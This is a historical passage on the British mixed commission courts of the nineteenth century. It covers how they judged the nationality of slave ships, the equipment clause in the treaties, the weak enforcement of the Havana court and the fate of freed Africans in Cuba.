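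The instruction would have changed the result, because the owner would have counted as a Brazilian. Brazil had agreed to a total ban from 1830, so the ship's position south of the equator would not have protected him. But the instruction came six months after the captives had sailed from Freetown.

Judges combined the residence test with a test of the ship's course of trade, meaning where its voyages began and ended and who directed its business. Martinez traces both tests to the admiralty courts, which judged a ship by its ownership and trade as well as its papers. The tests were especially useful after 1835, when Spain let the mixed commissions condemn ships equipped for slaving even if they had no captives aboard. Portugal had not agreed to this, so many slavers moved to its flag.

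Three cases from 1838 show how much depended on nationality. The *Opposição*, the *Diligente* and the *Sirse* all sailed under Portuguese flags, but the Freetown court condemned them as Spanish. It relied on the residence test for the *Opposição* and on the course of trade for the *Sirse*. The commissioners had no doubt that the *Sirse* was equipped for slaving, but this was an offence only if the ship was Spanish.

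Denman later commanded his own cruiser, HMS *Wanderer*. On 3 June 1840 he seized the *São Paolo de Loando* at the Gallinas, a slave-trading river down the coast from Freetown. The schooner flew the Portuguese flag, but he suspected that it belonged to a Spaniard. According to the Mixed Court report on the ship, the British-Spanish court opened the case on 11 June and condemned it a week later.

### The Eliza Davidson

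Two months earlier Denman had captured the *Eliza Davidson*, which was better disguised. It was a brig built in New York, with a Baltimore register, an American master and a mostly American crew. The United States had not given Britain a right of search, so the British-Spanish court could condemn the ship only if it was really Spanish.

The Mixed Court report of 24 April 1840 explains how the judges reached that conclusion. In December 1839 John Mattison, one of the registered owners, had signed a contract to charter the brig to Simon de Teran of Havana, a partner in the well-known slave-trading firm Pedro Martinez and Company. Teran paid $8,500 for two years' use and agreed to cover the crew, food, repairs and port charges.

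The judges thought this was a disguised sale. The captors had produced evidence that an American ship of that size would be worth little more than half the $8,500 Teran had paid after seven or eight years, and this one was about twelve years old. On those figures, he had paid nearly twice the ship's value to rent it. The master put its price at $12,000, which would make the payment about 70 per cent of its value.

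The judges also argued, independently of the price, that someone who hired a ship for a fixed term and took over its whole management should be treated as its owner when it traded illegally. English commercial law already gave such a person the owner's liabilities. Teran was Spanish by birth and did business in Havana, so he counted as a Spaniard by both origin and residence. The course of trade also pointed to Spain, since the voyage had begun at Havana and was to end there, and Havana merchants had supplied the cargo.

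The court still had to find that the brig was slaving. The brig had delivered goods to José Alvarez, who ran a slave-trading post on the Gallinas, and had then collected 130 tons of rice for him. It carried far more water casks than a lawful trader needed. Two boys, Enjahe and Wurrah, were on board. The master said he had taken them on a short trip to learn English and wait at table, but his steward had heard him talk of taking them home to his children.

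The boys gave evidence themselves. Enjahe described how a trader had bought him and his mother inland and sold him at the post, where the men were in irons. He had heard that everyone held there would leave on the brig once the master had found enough rice.

The court condemned the ship on 18 April, ten days after it arrived, and freed both boys. Palmerston's legal adviser approved the decision. The evidence of Spanish control was strong, but nobody had tested it hard. The Baltimore owners made no claim, and the court refused the master time to fetch witnesses because he had no authority to act for the owners. The court also put a heavy burden on the ship, holding that traders on a slaving coast had a duty "sedulously to avoid every circumstance of suspicion".

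### What the partner states had agreed to

Brazil objected to the residence test almost at once. In February 1835 its foreign minister, Manoel Alves Branco, refused to tell the Brazilian commissioners to follow it. He accepted that the general law of nations contained such a rule, but said it did not apply to the mixed courts, which two governments had created by treaty to control their own subjects. John Dodson, who had succeeded Jenner as King's Advocate, answered that a Portuguese merchant who settled in Brazil became Brazilian in everything to do with commerce.

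The sources conflict on whether Brazil accepted the rule. Martinez cites a letter of November 1835 in which the British commissioners at Rio reported that it had, but Brito finds that the Brazilian side generally kept residence out of the court's deliberations. The judges still agreed in most cases, usually because they found the papers fraudulent.

Branco's objection is stronger against the residence test than against the *Eliza Davidson* judgment. The judges in the *Eliza Davidson* case decided that a Spaniard controlled the ship, and Spain had agreed to let the court try Spanish ships. The owner of the *Maria da Gloria* really was Portuguese, and Portugal had deliberately withheld the right to detain its subjects' ships south of the equator. Palmerston's residence test would have brought him under a treaty between Britain and Brazil. The test had a good practical justification, since merchants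 living in Brazil could otherwise escape Brazil's ban by relying on their birthplace. But Brazil had to agree to that reading of its treaty, and in 1835 its foreign minister said plainly that it did not.

Britain went further in 1838. A Portuguese decree of 1837 had narrowed the conditions under which a ship could count as Portuguese. Palmerston told the British commissioners at Rio to apply the decree to ships belonging to Portuguese residents of Brazil, and to treat any ship that did not meet its conditions as Brazilian. Britain was now using a Portuguese domestic law to bring more ships under its treaty with Brazil.

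The *Eliza Davidson* raised a different problem of consent, because the United States had no judge on the court and had not agreed to its authority. American diplomats protested repeatedly when British officers boarded ships flying the American flag. In December 1841 the British government ordered the navy to leave American ships alone, even if they carried captives, although officers could still check a ship's papers if they suspected it was not really American.

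Both tests also came too late to guide an officer at sea, who had to decide whether he could seize a ship before any court had ruled on its nationality. In 1839 Palmerston asked Dodson for clear criteria for the navy. Dodson replied on 19 August that an officer could treat false papers as grounds for seizure if he could prove that the ship belonged to another nation, but warned that he took on "a serious responsibility" if he was wrong. Five days later Britain enacted a law that let its navy seize Portuguese slavers on either side of the equator and take them to purely British courts.

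## The equipment clause: condemning ships with no captives aboard

Captors faced limits based on nationality and latitude, and the first three treaties also protected any ship with no captives on board. The Spanish treaty's instructions to naval officers, which pdavis.nl reproduces, forbade them to detain such a ship "on any account or pretence whatever".

A slave ship could therefore wait off the African coast with shackles in the hold and planks ready for a slave deck. A British officer who came aboard and saw all this still had to leave, because he risked paying damages if he seized the ship before it had loaded captives, however obvious its purpose. The ship's captain chose when to load, and he had to avoid the cruisers only from then until he landed the captives. British law was stricter with British subjects, who could lose a ship merely for fitting it out for the trade under the Slave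 Trade Act of 1824, extracted in the Irish Statute Book.

Some captains who had already taken captives aboard also took advantage of the rule by putting them ashore when a cruiser approached and leaving them there until the search was over. According to a history of the treaties on pdavis.nl, some captains threw captives overboard.

### The articles of 1822 and 1823

Spain and the Netherlands agreed in December 1822 to stop captains from escaping in this way, and Portugal followed in March 1823. Under the new articles, the courts were to condemn an empty ship if there was "clear and undeniable Proof" that its crew had taken even one captive aboard for illegal traffic on the same voyage. Martinez lists the evidence that judges used in these cases: the ship's papers, witnesses, the circumstances of the capture, objects found on board and the smell, which was unmistakable on a ship that had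 recently carried hundreds of people.

The captor still had to prove that the ship had carried captives earlier in the voyage, so the articles did not help against a ship that had yet to load any. The chronology on pdavis.nl describes the Portuguese articles of 1823 as an equipment clause, but Martinez groups them with the Spanish article on captives carried earlier in the voyage. She is almost certainly right, since Britain later pressed Portugal hard for an equipment clause and Portugal refused.

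### The Dutch clause and the court in Suriname

The Netherlands was the first partner to let the courts condemn a ship for its fittings. It agreed to this in a further article signed on 25 January 1823, less than four weeks after the previous ones. The article lists nine kinds of suspicious equipment, any one of which could lead to condemnation (*Treaty between His Britannic Majesty and His Majesty the King*, pdavis.nl).

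The clause applied to Dutch ships only near the slaving coast. The captor had to find the ship between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south, either at anchor on the African coast or sailing within one degree (roughly sixty nautical miles) west of it.

Martinez says that the Dutch readily agreed to the clause, but that it had little effect because slavers rarely used the Dutch flag after 1817. The caseload supports this. Of the 623 cases that pdavis.nl counts in the mixed courts between 1819 and 1845, the British-Dutch court at Freetown heard 21 and the one in Suriname heard only one, though Suriname was also across the Atlantic from the navy's main patrol.

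The agreements remained in force long after the work had ended. Britain did not formally withdraw from the articles of December 1822 until 9 May 1922, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Explanatory And Additional Articles to the Treaty Concluded at The Hague*.

### Spain, Portugal and the spread of the clause

Spain and Portugal mattered far more, because slavers often sailed under their flags. The British judges at Freetown repeatedly urged London to obtain an equipment clause from both. Spain refused in 1830 but accepted the idea in September 1834.

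While the two governments were still negotiating, the abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the House of Commons to support the seizure of equipped but empty ships. According to Hansard's record of the debate on 19 May 1835, members objected less to this than to his proposal to break up condemned ships. Joseph Hume thought breaking them up was a waste, since they could serve other purposes. Buxton replied that their peculiar fittings made them unfit for anything else, so a buyer would probably use them for slaving again. The House passed his motion.

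George Villiers and Francisco Martinez de la Rosa signed the new treaty with Spain on 28 June 1835, according to the catalogue entry for the Bodleian Libraries' *Printed copy of the Treaty between His Majesty and the Queen Regent*. Spanish officials at Havana, who had to apply the treaty, had still not received word of it on 10 January 1836. The British statute that put it into effect, the National Maritime Museum's *An Act for carrying into effect a treaty made between His Majesty*, dates from 30 March 1836.

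Portugal resisted an equipment clause until July 1842. By then Britain had been seizing Portuguese slave ships under its own law for almost three years. France accepted a similar clause in 1833 but kept the trials in its own courts, and Austria, Prussia and Russia followed in a joint treaty of 1841. Brazil never ratified an equipment clause, but from 1839 the mixed courts condemned Brazilian ships equipped for the slave trade anyway, by reading the existing treaty as if it already covered them. Brazilian judges disputed that reading.

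### The ten suspicious articles

The Portuguese treaty of 1842 contains a fully developed version of the clause. Its text appeared in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper. A warship could detain a British or Portuguese merchant ship that had any of the following:

1. hatches with open gratings, where merchant ships usually had closed ones;
2. more partitions in the hold or on deck than a lawful trader needed;
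3. spare planks fitted for laying a second deck, known as a slave deck;
4. shackles, bolts or handcuffs;
5. more water, in casks or tanks, than a merchant crew would drink;
6. an extraordinary number of water casks or other containers for liquid;
7. more mess tubs, from which people ate, than the crew needed;
8. a boiler or other cooking apparatus that was too big for the crew or could be enlarged, or more than one of ordinary size;
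9. much more rice, manioc flour, maize or other food than the crew was likely to need;
10. more mats or matting than the crew needed.

Shackles were easy to recognise. Most of the other items were judged by quantity, so an officer had to estimate how much an honest crew of the same size would use. The treaty gave lawful traders two ways to protect themselves in advance. Merchants who bought palm oil in Africa needed many empty casks, so a captain could carry a customs certificate showing that the owners had given security to use the casks only for palm oil or other lawful goods. Food did not count against a ship if the manifest listed it as cargo.

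The equipment could also void the treaty's exemption for settlers' household slaves. A Portuguese settler leaving Africa for good could take up to ten household slaves to certain Portuguese islands if they were unconfined and clothed like Europeans. But if any of the suspicious equipment was on board, the court was to condemn the ship and free the slaves, according to the preceding page of The Gazette.

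### What one item proved

Proof of a single item was prima facie evidence that the ship was engaged in the slave trade, meaning it was sufficient unless the other side disproved it. The item did not have to be there when the officer came aboard, because the captor could instead prove that the ship had carried it earlier on the same voyage. Throwing shackles into the sea therefore did not help a captain if a witness had seen them.

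The burden then passed to the master or owners. Under the Portuguese treaty, they needed "clear and incontestably satisfactory evidence" that the ship was on lawful business when the officer detained it, and that it needed each of the suspicious items for lawful purposes on that voyage. If they failed on either point, the court had to condemn the ship.

Other treaties were easier on owners. The Dutch clause required only "satisfactory" evidence that the ship was lawfully employed. So did Britain's 1841 treaty with Ecuador, reproduced in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*, although its equipment list had the same ten headings as the Portuguese one. A trader who had a good general explanation but no particular reason for carrying a second boiler might have kept his ship under the Dutch or Ecuadorian wording but lost it under the Portuguese.

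The case of the *Republicano* illustrates a good answer to a charge of illegal equipment. According to pdavis.nl's *Mixed Court report on seized 'Republicano'*, the court's surveyors found little to support the charge, except that the brig carried more than enough plank for a second deck and large spars that could serve as its beams. The master explained that he had bought the timber at public auction and that it came from the *Adelaide*, a recently condemned schooner. He had declared it at the custom house as cargo. Because slave ships were broken up and their timber sold, an honest buyer could acquire materials that the treaty treated as suspicious.

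An owner who won his case might still receive nothing. If the ship had any of the listed items, Article X of the Portuguese treaty ruled out compensation for the detention, even when the court did not condemn the ship. The article gives no reason, but it is easy to see what it did for the captor. At the earlier rate of £10 a day for a 200-ton ship, sixty days of unlawful detention cost the captor £600. Suppose that his share of the prize would also have been £600. He would then have needed a better than even chance of winning before the seizure was worth the risk. In general, with a prize worth *V*, damages of *D* and a probability *p* of condemnation, the captor could expect to gain only if

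*p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*)

Article X reduced *D* to zero for a captor who found one of the items. If the case failed, he lost only time, so he could risk bringing doubtful cases.

This shifted the loss from an honest mistake from the captor to the trader. The shift had some justification, because the trader knew the list and could leave the items at home or get the right papers. Captors were still not fully protected. If the court decided that a ship's water supply was normal for its crew, the ship had never had the suspicious item, so on the article's wording the owner could still claim damages. Ecuador obtained a softer rule that let the court pay an acquitted owner something for the delay out of the prize fund if fairness required it. Britain later adopted the stricter approach in an Act, reproduced on pdavis.nl, that presumes an equipped ship is a slaver and denies damages even if the court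 restores the ship.

### The Sirse

Even when a ship's equipment was obvious, its captor still had a lot to prove, as the case of the *Sirse* shows. HMS *Buzzard* detained the schooner in 1838, according to *Sirse ship citations in the ship database*. It was one of the ships that the Freetown court condemned as Spanish despite their Portuguese flags.

Martinez cites the court's report on the *Sirse* to illustrate the evidence judges considered in equipment cases, such as manacles and chains, planks for a slave deck, and far more food and water than the crew needed.

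The presumption in the clause did not help the captor prove that the ship was Spanish, because a second boiler might be evidence of a ship's purpose but not of its ownership. To establish ownership, the judges had to rely on separate evidence about the schooner's course of trade.

If the court had accepted the Portuguese papers, the same equipment could at most have supported a claim that the crew had already taken captives aboard on that voyage. The captor would have needed clear proof of that claim. Without it, the court would have had to release the ship, even though everyone present knew it was a slaver.

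Once the court had settled that a ship was Spanish, it could decide an equipment case quickly. Joseph Denman detained the *Maria Rosaria*, a Spanish schooner from Havana, on 9 June 1840. It reached Freetown on 14 June and the court condemned it ten days later, according to pdavis.nl's *Mixed Court report on seized 'Maria Rosaria'*.

### More empty ships, fewer people freed

The new rule brought more ships without captives into Freetown harbour. According to Hansard, Captain Pechell, a naval officer in the House of Commons, reported in April 1838 that the navy had captured 29 ships under the Spanish equipment treaty. Nineteen were empty and nine had captives on board, which leaves one unexplained. In 1839, 43 of the 61 ships that the Freetown courts tried were empty, and in 1841, 20 of 22 were. Half of those 20 were tried in the British-Brazilian court, so their cases depended on the disputed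 reading of the Brazilian treaty.

Over their whole history, the mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships with no captives on board, by Martinez's count. That is more than a third of all their cases, though the count may include ships that had carried captives earlier in the voyage.

Pechell was answering an accusation that naval officers let empty slave ships go so that they could catch them later with captives on board. The officers had a motive, since the Crown paid them a bounty for each captive. Pechell's figures show that officers often did seize empty ships. The figures cannot show that no officer ever waited, because they do not record whether a cruiser had seen any of the nine loaded ships before.

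Seizing a ship before it loaded captives spared people the voyage, but it left the court with nobody to free. The Freetown courts emancipated 3,283 people in 1839 and only 306 in 1841. The fall came partly from a smaller number of cases and partly from other measures. The commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841* attributed it to the destruction of several slave-trading posts, a close blockade and the activity of the cruisers.

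The people a seized slaver had been coming to collect usually remained prisoners on shore. Captain Edward Butterfield captured forty ships between 1840 and 1842. He told Parliament that the captives on the last one had spent fourteen months in barracoons, the slave traders' holding pens, because no slaver could get out of the port.

Another officer, Henry Matson, testified that the trade on the west coast had fallen greatly after Spain accepted the clause. He said he knew this because he had been there for nearly the whole time. He was well placed to see what happened on that coast, but he could not separate the clause's effect from the effects of everything else the navy was doing. Martinez finds that the slave trade as a whole was growing in the years after 1835.

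### The move to the Portuguese flag

Slavers could avoid the Spanish equipment clause by no longer presenting their ships as Spanish. In Martinez's count of known voyages, use of the Spanish flag fell noticeably after 1835 and use of the Portuguese flag rose sharply. She describes the rise as correlated with the Spanish clause but does not say that the clause caused it.

Of the 61 ships in the Freetown cases of 1839, 48 had Portuguese papers, but only seven belonged to Portuguese settlements, according to the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839*. Most of the rest traded from Cuba or Puerto Rico. Of the 37 ships that came before the British-Spanish court, two had Spanish papers and 30 had Portuguese passports. In 1841 seven of the eleven ships in the Cuban trade were under the Portuguese flag, and all seven had sailed from Havana.

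These figures establish that Spanish slavers were hiding behind Portuguese papers, but they are weaker evidence of why. One rival explanation is Brazil's 1830 ban on the trade, which gave slavers based in Brazil their own reason to use the Portuguese flag. The general growth of the trade would also have raised the numbers. The flag was also attractive because British warships could not detain Portuguese slavers south of the equator, but that had been true for years by 1835, so it does not explain a sudden rise.

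The court figures cover only captured ships, and they also reflect how the judges assigned ships to courts. By 1839 the judges were sending supposedly Portuguese ships to the British-Spanish court whenever they could identify them as Spanish, because ships condemned there had to be broken up. That year 37 ships from the Spanish court were broken up, while 11 from the Portuguese court were sold whole. This is partly why so many ships in the Spanish court had Portuguese passports.

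Slavers who supplied Cuba lost the most by flying the Spanish flag after 1835, so the clause probably drove much of the change among them. Nobody has shown that it caused the whole rise.

Portuguese officials made the switch easy. Of the 48 sets of Portuguese papers in the 1839 cases, 39 came from Portugal's possessions in Africa and only six from Lisbon. Meanwhile, a decree printed in The Gazette required Portuguese officials to look for slaving equipment on ships bound for most of the African coast, searching them on the day of departure and seizing anything that pointed to the slave trade. In the Cape Verde Islands, which issued more of the papers than any other place, the commissioners had no doubt that the governor was conniving at the trade. They reported that two government schooners had carried slaves from the mainland in 1840.

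### American papers and hidden equipment

Slave traders could also keep suspicious goods off a slave ship until the last moment. In 1841 the commissioners learned that slave traders had set up three new posts on the Gallinas, and that an American vessel had brought their staff and supplies. If other ships delivered the food and equipment to the coast, as the *Eliza Davidson* had done with its rice, a cruiser that stopped the slave ship would find less evidence on board.

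Not every slaver took this trouble. On the *São Paolo de Loando*, another of Denman's captures, his men found a letter from a Spanish passenger to a trader at the Gallinas. According to the Mixed Court report, the passenger wrote that the schooner had come for 360 to 380 slaves and that he wanted another 20 for himself. The ship's slaving equipment was complete except for water.

Martinez says the evidence in equipment cases became less obvious as slavers grew more sophisticated. Changes in the treaties' wording suggest some of their tricks. In 1823 the Dutch clause covered boilers that were too large or too numerous. By 1842 the Portuguese treaty also covered a boiler "fitted for being made larger", presumably because slavers had begun to carry small ones they could extend.

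American papers protected a slave ship better than any disguise. British officers had no treaty right to search ships under the American flag, so a slaver could sail to Africa under that flag and change to another once the captives were on board. American warships were little threat on the outward voyage, because for many years American law did not cover ships that were merely equipped for slaving. The Freetown commissioners complained that American consuls at Havana, Matanzas and Bahia handed out papers readily.

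In 1839 the commissioners turned away twelve ships because of their American or Russian papers. Two of them, the *Florida* and the *Perry Spencer*, never went back to slaving. Their American captains, whom the real owners had hired to provide cover, had the ships cut up at Freetown, sold the pieces and kept the money.

The *Mary Cushing* was another of the twelve. After the commissioners turned the case away, the schooner kept its American papers until it had loaded its captives, and then became the *Sete de Avril*. The navy captured it again, and this time the court could condemn it.

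## The Havana court: a joint court in a port that profited from the trade

Many of the slavers tried at Freetown had sailed from Havana, where the treaty of 1817 placed the other British-Spanish court. Merchants there fitted out slave ships, and planters bought the captives. The court needed the captains general, the Spanish governors of Cuba, to carry out its judgments. Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, compares this court with the one at Rio and finds that successive captains general made large sums from slave traders' bribes.

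### Judges from the planter class

The first Spanish arbitrator, Francisco de Arango y Parreño, had done much to make Cuba dependent on the slave trade. When Britain offered Spain money to sign the treaty, he offered the king a large sum not to sign. He later came to believe the trade had to end. Neither he nor the first Spanish judge, Alejandro Ramírez, heard a case, because the British patrol in the Caribbean caught no slavers between 1820 and 1823.

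Their successor, Claudio Martínez de Pinillos, later Count of Villanueva, was perhaps even friendlier to the traders, in Nelson's view. The Count of Fernandina and the Marquis de las Delicias came after him, and both owed their fortunes to sugar grown by slaves. British officials seem to have complained about these two only in private. The court's Cuban-born secretary, Juan Francisco Cascales, was also a lawyer, auditor of the lottery and mayor of Havana, according to *The Juan Francisco Cascales' Registers of Liberated Africans*.

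The first British judge, Henry Kilbee, and his successor, William Sharp Macleay, sent London blunt reports on the trade. Later British officials had a weaker reputation. Campbell Dalrymple, R. B. Jackson and James Kennedy all owned slaves, and the abolitionist David Turnbull criticised commissioners for employing people whom the court had freed. Kennedy, judge from 1837 to 1851, also did archaeology in Mexico. George Backhouse, judge in the early 1850s, usually had his afternoons free.

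The court heard only about fifty cases in all, so even a diligent judge had little to do. Kennedy also looked for evidence outside the court. He once followed some Africans he suspected had just landed, until he realised that their children spoke Spanish. The post could also be dangerous. Backhouse was murdered in Havana, and the motive remains unexplained.

### The Relampago

In its first case, in 1824, the court acquitted a ship called the *Maria da Glória*. This was a different ship from the *Maria da Glória* whose captives crossed the Atlantic three times a decade later. The court condemned its first ship, the *Relampago*, later in 1824.

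On 29 December Kilbee described to London how officials had freed the captives. They wrote down a description of each person, gave him a name and hung a numbered piece of tin around his neck. They told him that he was free, but that he would have to live under other people's authority while he learned the language, the customs and how to earn a living. How long this lasted would depend largely on his conduct. They also asked whether he had relatives with him, and told him to look carefully at the interpreters so that he could recognise them later. Kilbee wondered whether branding might be a better way to mark people as free, but the court never adopted the idea.

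As at Freetown, officials kept a register of the people they freed. Lovejoy (2016), in *The Registers of Liberated Africans of the Havana Slave Trade Commission*, counts more than 10,000 people registered between 1824 and 1841. Cascales compiled the entries for 8,690 of them.

Kilbee reported that the emancipation of the *Relampago*'s captives had "excited considerable sensation" in the city. The court had sentenced nobody to prison, and the people it freed still had to work for others. But slave owners now lived alongside Africans whom a court had declared free because traders had brought them to Cuba illegally. Many of the owners' own slaves had arrived the same way. The city council asked the captain general, Francisco Dionisio Vives, to suspend the judgment.

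Vives firmly defended the slave trade, but he refused the council's request. He told the council that he might have considered it if the matter had involved only Spanish law. He could therefore comply with the treaty and let the British take the blame.

Macleay thought this was deliberate. In January 1829 he wrote that the Cuban government would find it difficult to disobey the court and had no need to. As long as it did not enforce Spain's own laws against the trade, it could carry out every judgment and let the traders believe that Britain had forced it to. If he was right, the captain general's obedience to the court was poor evidence that Spain was keeping its promise to end the trade.

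### The ships the court never saw

The court could judge only ships that captors brought to it. It could not stop a slaver from leaving Havana, search a beach or punish an owner. Kilbee named ships that were openly slaving, but the Spanish authorities ignored his reports. More than half a million captives reached Cuba while the court was open, according to *The Misfortune of Liberated Africans in Colonial Cuba, 1824–76* (2020).

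Macleay was able to work out why the losses did not deter the traders. Using an invoice from the *Firme*, a slaver that had come before the court, he calculated that an investor would avoid a loss if only one ship in three arrived safely. On that figure, each successful voyage brought in about three times its cost. If a voyage cost *C* and the navy captured a share *q* of the ships, with the investor losing everything on those voyages, then:

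average profit per voyage = 3(1 − *q*)*C* − *C* = (2 − 3*q*)*C*

If the navy caught one ship in ten, the investor would still make an average profit of 1.7 times his outlay. Even if the court condemned every slaver brought before it, the navy would have had to catch more than two ships in three to make the trade unprofitable.

Even a slaver that the navy stopped near Cuba might never reach the Havana court. Beeler (2006), in *Maritime Policing and the Pax Britannica*, follows Alexander Milne, the commander of HMS *Snake*, through three captures and near-captures in late 1837. On 23 November Milne took the *Arrogante*, which was sailing under Portuguese colours with 406 captives aboard. Only the court at Freetown could hear British-Portuguese cases, so slavers who switched to the Portuguese flag after 1835 became harder to bring before the court at Havana.

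The next day Milne stopped another ship under Portuguese colours, the *Maria Therese*. It had already landed its captives, and he let it go because he thought he could seize only a ship with captives on board. Under the articles of 1822 and 1823 he could perhaps have seized it anyway, but Beeler notes that they seem to have been aimed at slavers who put captives ashore in Africa just before a search, so Milne may have been right to hesitate. The smell in the hold, which was evidence that the ship had carried captives, could also have faded by the time it reached Freetown.

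On 4 December Milne chased the *Matilda*, a ship sailing under Spanish colours with 259 captives from Angola. It was bound for Santiago de Cuba but had overshot the port. This time the Havana court had jurisdiction, and Milne sent the ship there.

Once captives were ashore, only the Spanish authorities could act. In July 1859 the British consul, Joseph Crawford, told the captain general that a trustworthy source had reported a landing near Sagua, on the north coast. The authorities recovered only about seventy people. British railway workers were accused of helping to move the others inland by train. In other cases, local officials investigated a reported landing and concluded that it had never happened.

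Some captains general did try to stop the trade, but they had little support in Cuba. Slave traders paid for a petition to remove Jerónimo Valdés in 1842. When Juan de la Pezuela issued decrees against the trade in the 1850s, the Cuban elite ostracised him, and they humiliated him when he left. They welcomed his successor, who was much friendlier to the traders, with great ceremony.

In 1840 Britain proposed to let the court decide whether people already held in Cuba had been brought there illegally. This would have removed the court's main weakness, its dependence on the navy to catch ships. It would also have threatened much of the island's slave property, since Spain had banned all slave imports from Africa in 1820. Spanish officials and Cuba's leading corporations rejected the plan.

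Britain did not press as hard in Cuba as it did in Brazil. Nelson attributes much of this caution to the fear that Spain might lose the island to the United States. Opponents in Havana worked mainly through the city council, planters' organisations and the captain general, whereas at Rio in April 1839 a crowd of several hundred surrounded the courthouse and forced the judges to suspend a trial.

### Reporting on the trade

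Like their colleagues at Freetown, the British judges sent intelligence to London for the navy, and the squadrons off Africa and Cuba often acted on information from commissioners and consuls. This was probably the best use of the judges' position in Havana, because they could learn who was fitting out a ship before it sailed, while a naval officer off Africa might see only its Portuguese papers.

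The judges' reports also provide some of the best surviving estimates of the trade to Cuba. The judges knew that they missed some arrivals, so they generally added a third to their figures, which assumed that they had missed a quarter of all arrivals.

The Spanish authorities were reluctant to help. In 1836 a British commissioner asked for copies of customs records for ships leaving for the Cape Verde Islands, because he suspected the ships were going to collect slaves. The captain general, Miguel Tacón, took up the request with the Count of Villanueva, who had himself served on the court. The title of the resulting file shows that officials were still debating whether to hand over the records.

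The judges also depended on informers, who took serious risks. A Spanish order of 1826 promised freedom to any slave who reported an illegal landing, but it offered no money to other informers. In 1848 Juan Manuel Besamillas, a mate on a slave ship, reported his own ship in return for a promised pardon. The governor of Mariel, near Havana, caught the ship as it was landing its captives and removed 130 of them. Five had died at sea, and the traders sold the remaining twenty.

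The authorities then arrested Besamillas. He had been in prison for about three years when Palmerston took up his case in February 1851. Palmerston accused the Spanish of wanting revenge and of caring more about who had informed than about the leads they had received. Besamillas had his own grievance against the slavers, who he said had cheated him of his wages. But he had helped to free 130 people, and his punishment gave other sailors a strong reason to keep quiet.

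### Declared free, but still forced to work

The Cuban government did not openly defy the court's judgments. It accepted the people the court had declared free, known as emancipados, and hired them out as apprentices. Men were supposed to serve five years, and women and children seven. But when a term ended, officials could renew the contract without asking the worker.

Tacón, who governed from 1834 to 1838, made this a source of revenue. He charged six to nine ounces of gold for each emancipado when a slave cost about 20 to 23, so an employer could get several years of a person's labour for between a quarter and just under half of the price of a slave. Turnbull argued that employers treated emancipados worse than slaves because they had no stake in their health after the contract ended. The higher fees gave employers another reason to work them hard.

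Some employers went further and sold emancipados as slaves. A nineteen-year-old called Maba arrived on the *Aguila* in 1832. Officials renamed him Pedro Alejandrino and sent him to work on Havana's aqueduct. His name later appeared on a list of workers who had died there, but somebody had secretly sold him to a colonel, who called him Mateo.

In 1843 he asked for his freedom. The other side produced a bill of sale claiming he had been sold in 1830, when he was about eight. Three men from the *Aguila* recognised him, and his original emancipation certificate described a scar on his head. The authorities freed him. The court's records had worked as intended, but only because he had come forward and people who had known him on the ship were still there to identify him.

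Others could prove who they were and still not be freed. In 1857 Crawford, by then the British judge, intervened for a woman named Trinidad who had served as an apprentice for 21 years. The captain general refused to release her because, he wrote, everyone who had arrived on the same ship would then make "similar pretensions", as would people who had been in Cuba even longer.

Some emancipados paid for the freedom that the court had already declared. Four of them were in a group that left Havana for Lagos in 1854. The group included a married couple from the *Negrito*, which the court had condemned 22 years earlier. In 1865 a captain general assigned emancipados to planters just as a royal decree was about to free them. Spain guaranteed the emancipados' freedom in 1870, but they had to work for less than the market wage for another six years.

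### Removals and the Romney

Britain tried to protect some of the captives by taking them out of Cuba. The first group went to Trinidad in 1833, during a cholera epidemic. The treaty of 1835 made the country whose ship had captured a slaver responsible for the people on board, so Britain could send captives from the slavers it caught to its own colonies. This protected them from Cuban employers, but it also supplied labour to British planters, and Nelson finds that officials paid little attention to where the captives wanted to go.

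In 1837 Britain stationed an old warship, HMS *Romney*, in Havana harbour as a safe temporary shelter for captives from slave ships, with medical staff and a guard. That December it took in 254 people from the *Matilda* and kept them for twelve days. In early 1841 it received 252 captives from the *Jesus Maria*, 248 of them children. Some of the captives had been raped during the voyage, but the Havana court would not hear evidence about it, so officials in the Bahamas took their testimony.

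Tacón had welcomed the ship as protection against disease until he learned that its guards would be free black soldiers from a British West India regiment. He would not let them ashore, and Madrid lifted the ban only in 1839. In 1840 an overseer whipped a black woman who was with one of the soldiers, Francis Graham. When Graham tried to protect her, the overseer beat him over the head. Spanish officials blamed the soldiers for causing a disturbance.

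Even on the *Romney*, the British protected only people with a legal claim to freedom. In 1837 a slave who feared his mistress would punish him hid on board, and the British quickly handed him back. Cuban planters and officials still thought the ship encouraged their slaves and insulted Spanish sovereignty. In 1845 Britain gave in to Spanish pressure, sold the *Romney* to Spain and agreed to house the captives on land.

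## How the joint courts were bypassed and ended, 1839 to 1871

When Britain gave up the *Romney* in 1845, it was still dealing with Spain through their shared courts. It had been harsher with Portugal and Brazil. When they refused to agree to stronger treaties, Britain began trying their slave ships in its own vice-admiralty courts, Portugal's from 1839 and Brazil's from 1845. Portugal soon accepted new joint courts, but Brazil never did. Britain set up the last joint courts with the United States in 1862, and judges were appointed to them, but they heard no cases.

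### Portugal: from a British Act to a new treaty

By 1839 British diplomats had spent more than four years trying to get Portugal to extend the right of search and accept an equipment clause. Palmerston described the talks to the House of Commons in a speech printed in Hansard's *Slave Trade Portugal*. Portugal would not call slave trading piracy, even with a penalty short of death. It wanted the treaty to expire after a fixed time, which Palmerston took as a sign that it meant to resume the trade. It asked why it should have mixed commissions when France did not. It also rejected joint supervision of freed captives, because its laws did not allow foreign interference.

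Palmerston called these objections frivolous. By his count, Britain had already paid Portugal and its shipowners more than £750,000, and Portuguese officials were making fortunes from the trade their government had promised to stop.

His legal argument began with the convention of 1817, which allowed Portuguese slave trading only between Portuguese territories south of the equator. Portugal had no colonies left in the Americas after Brazil became independent, so every slave voyage across the Atlantic under its flag broke the convention. Britain then argued that Portugal's failure to keep its promises entitled Britain to enforce them by any means necessary.

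The first step was sound, but the second was weak. Portugal had let British warships detain its slavers only north of the equator, and only for trial in a court with a Portuguese judge. Portugal's breach of the convention might have justified a claim for compensation, or even a war, but it is hard to see how the breach gave Britain powers that Portugal had deliberately withheld. In *Le Louis*, Scott had already refused to infer a right of search from a promise to end the trade. Martinez finds that Palmerston knew his argument was debatable. Palmerston wrote privately to the British envoy in Lisbon that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because several of its colonies "would suit us remarkably well".

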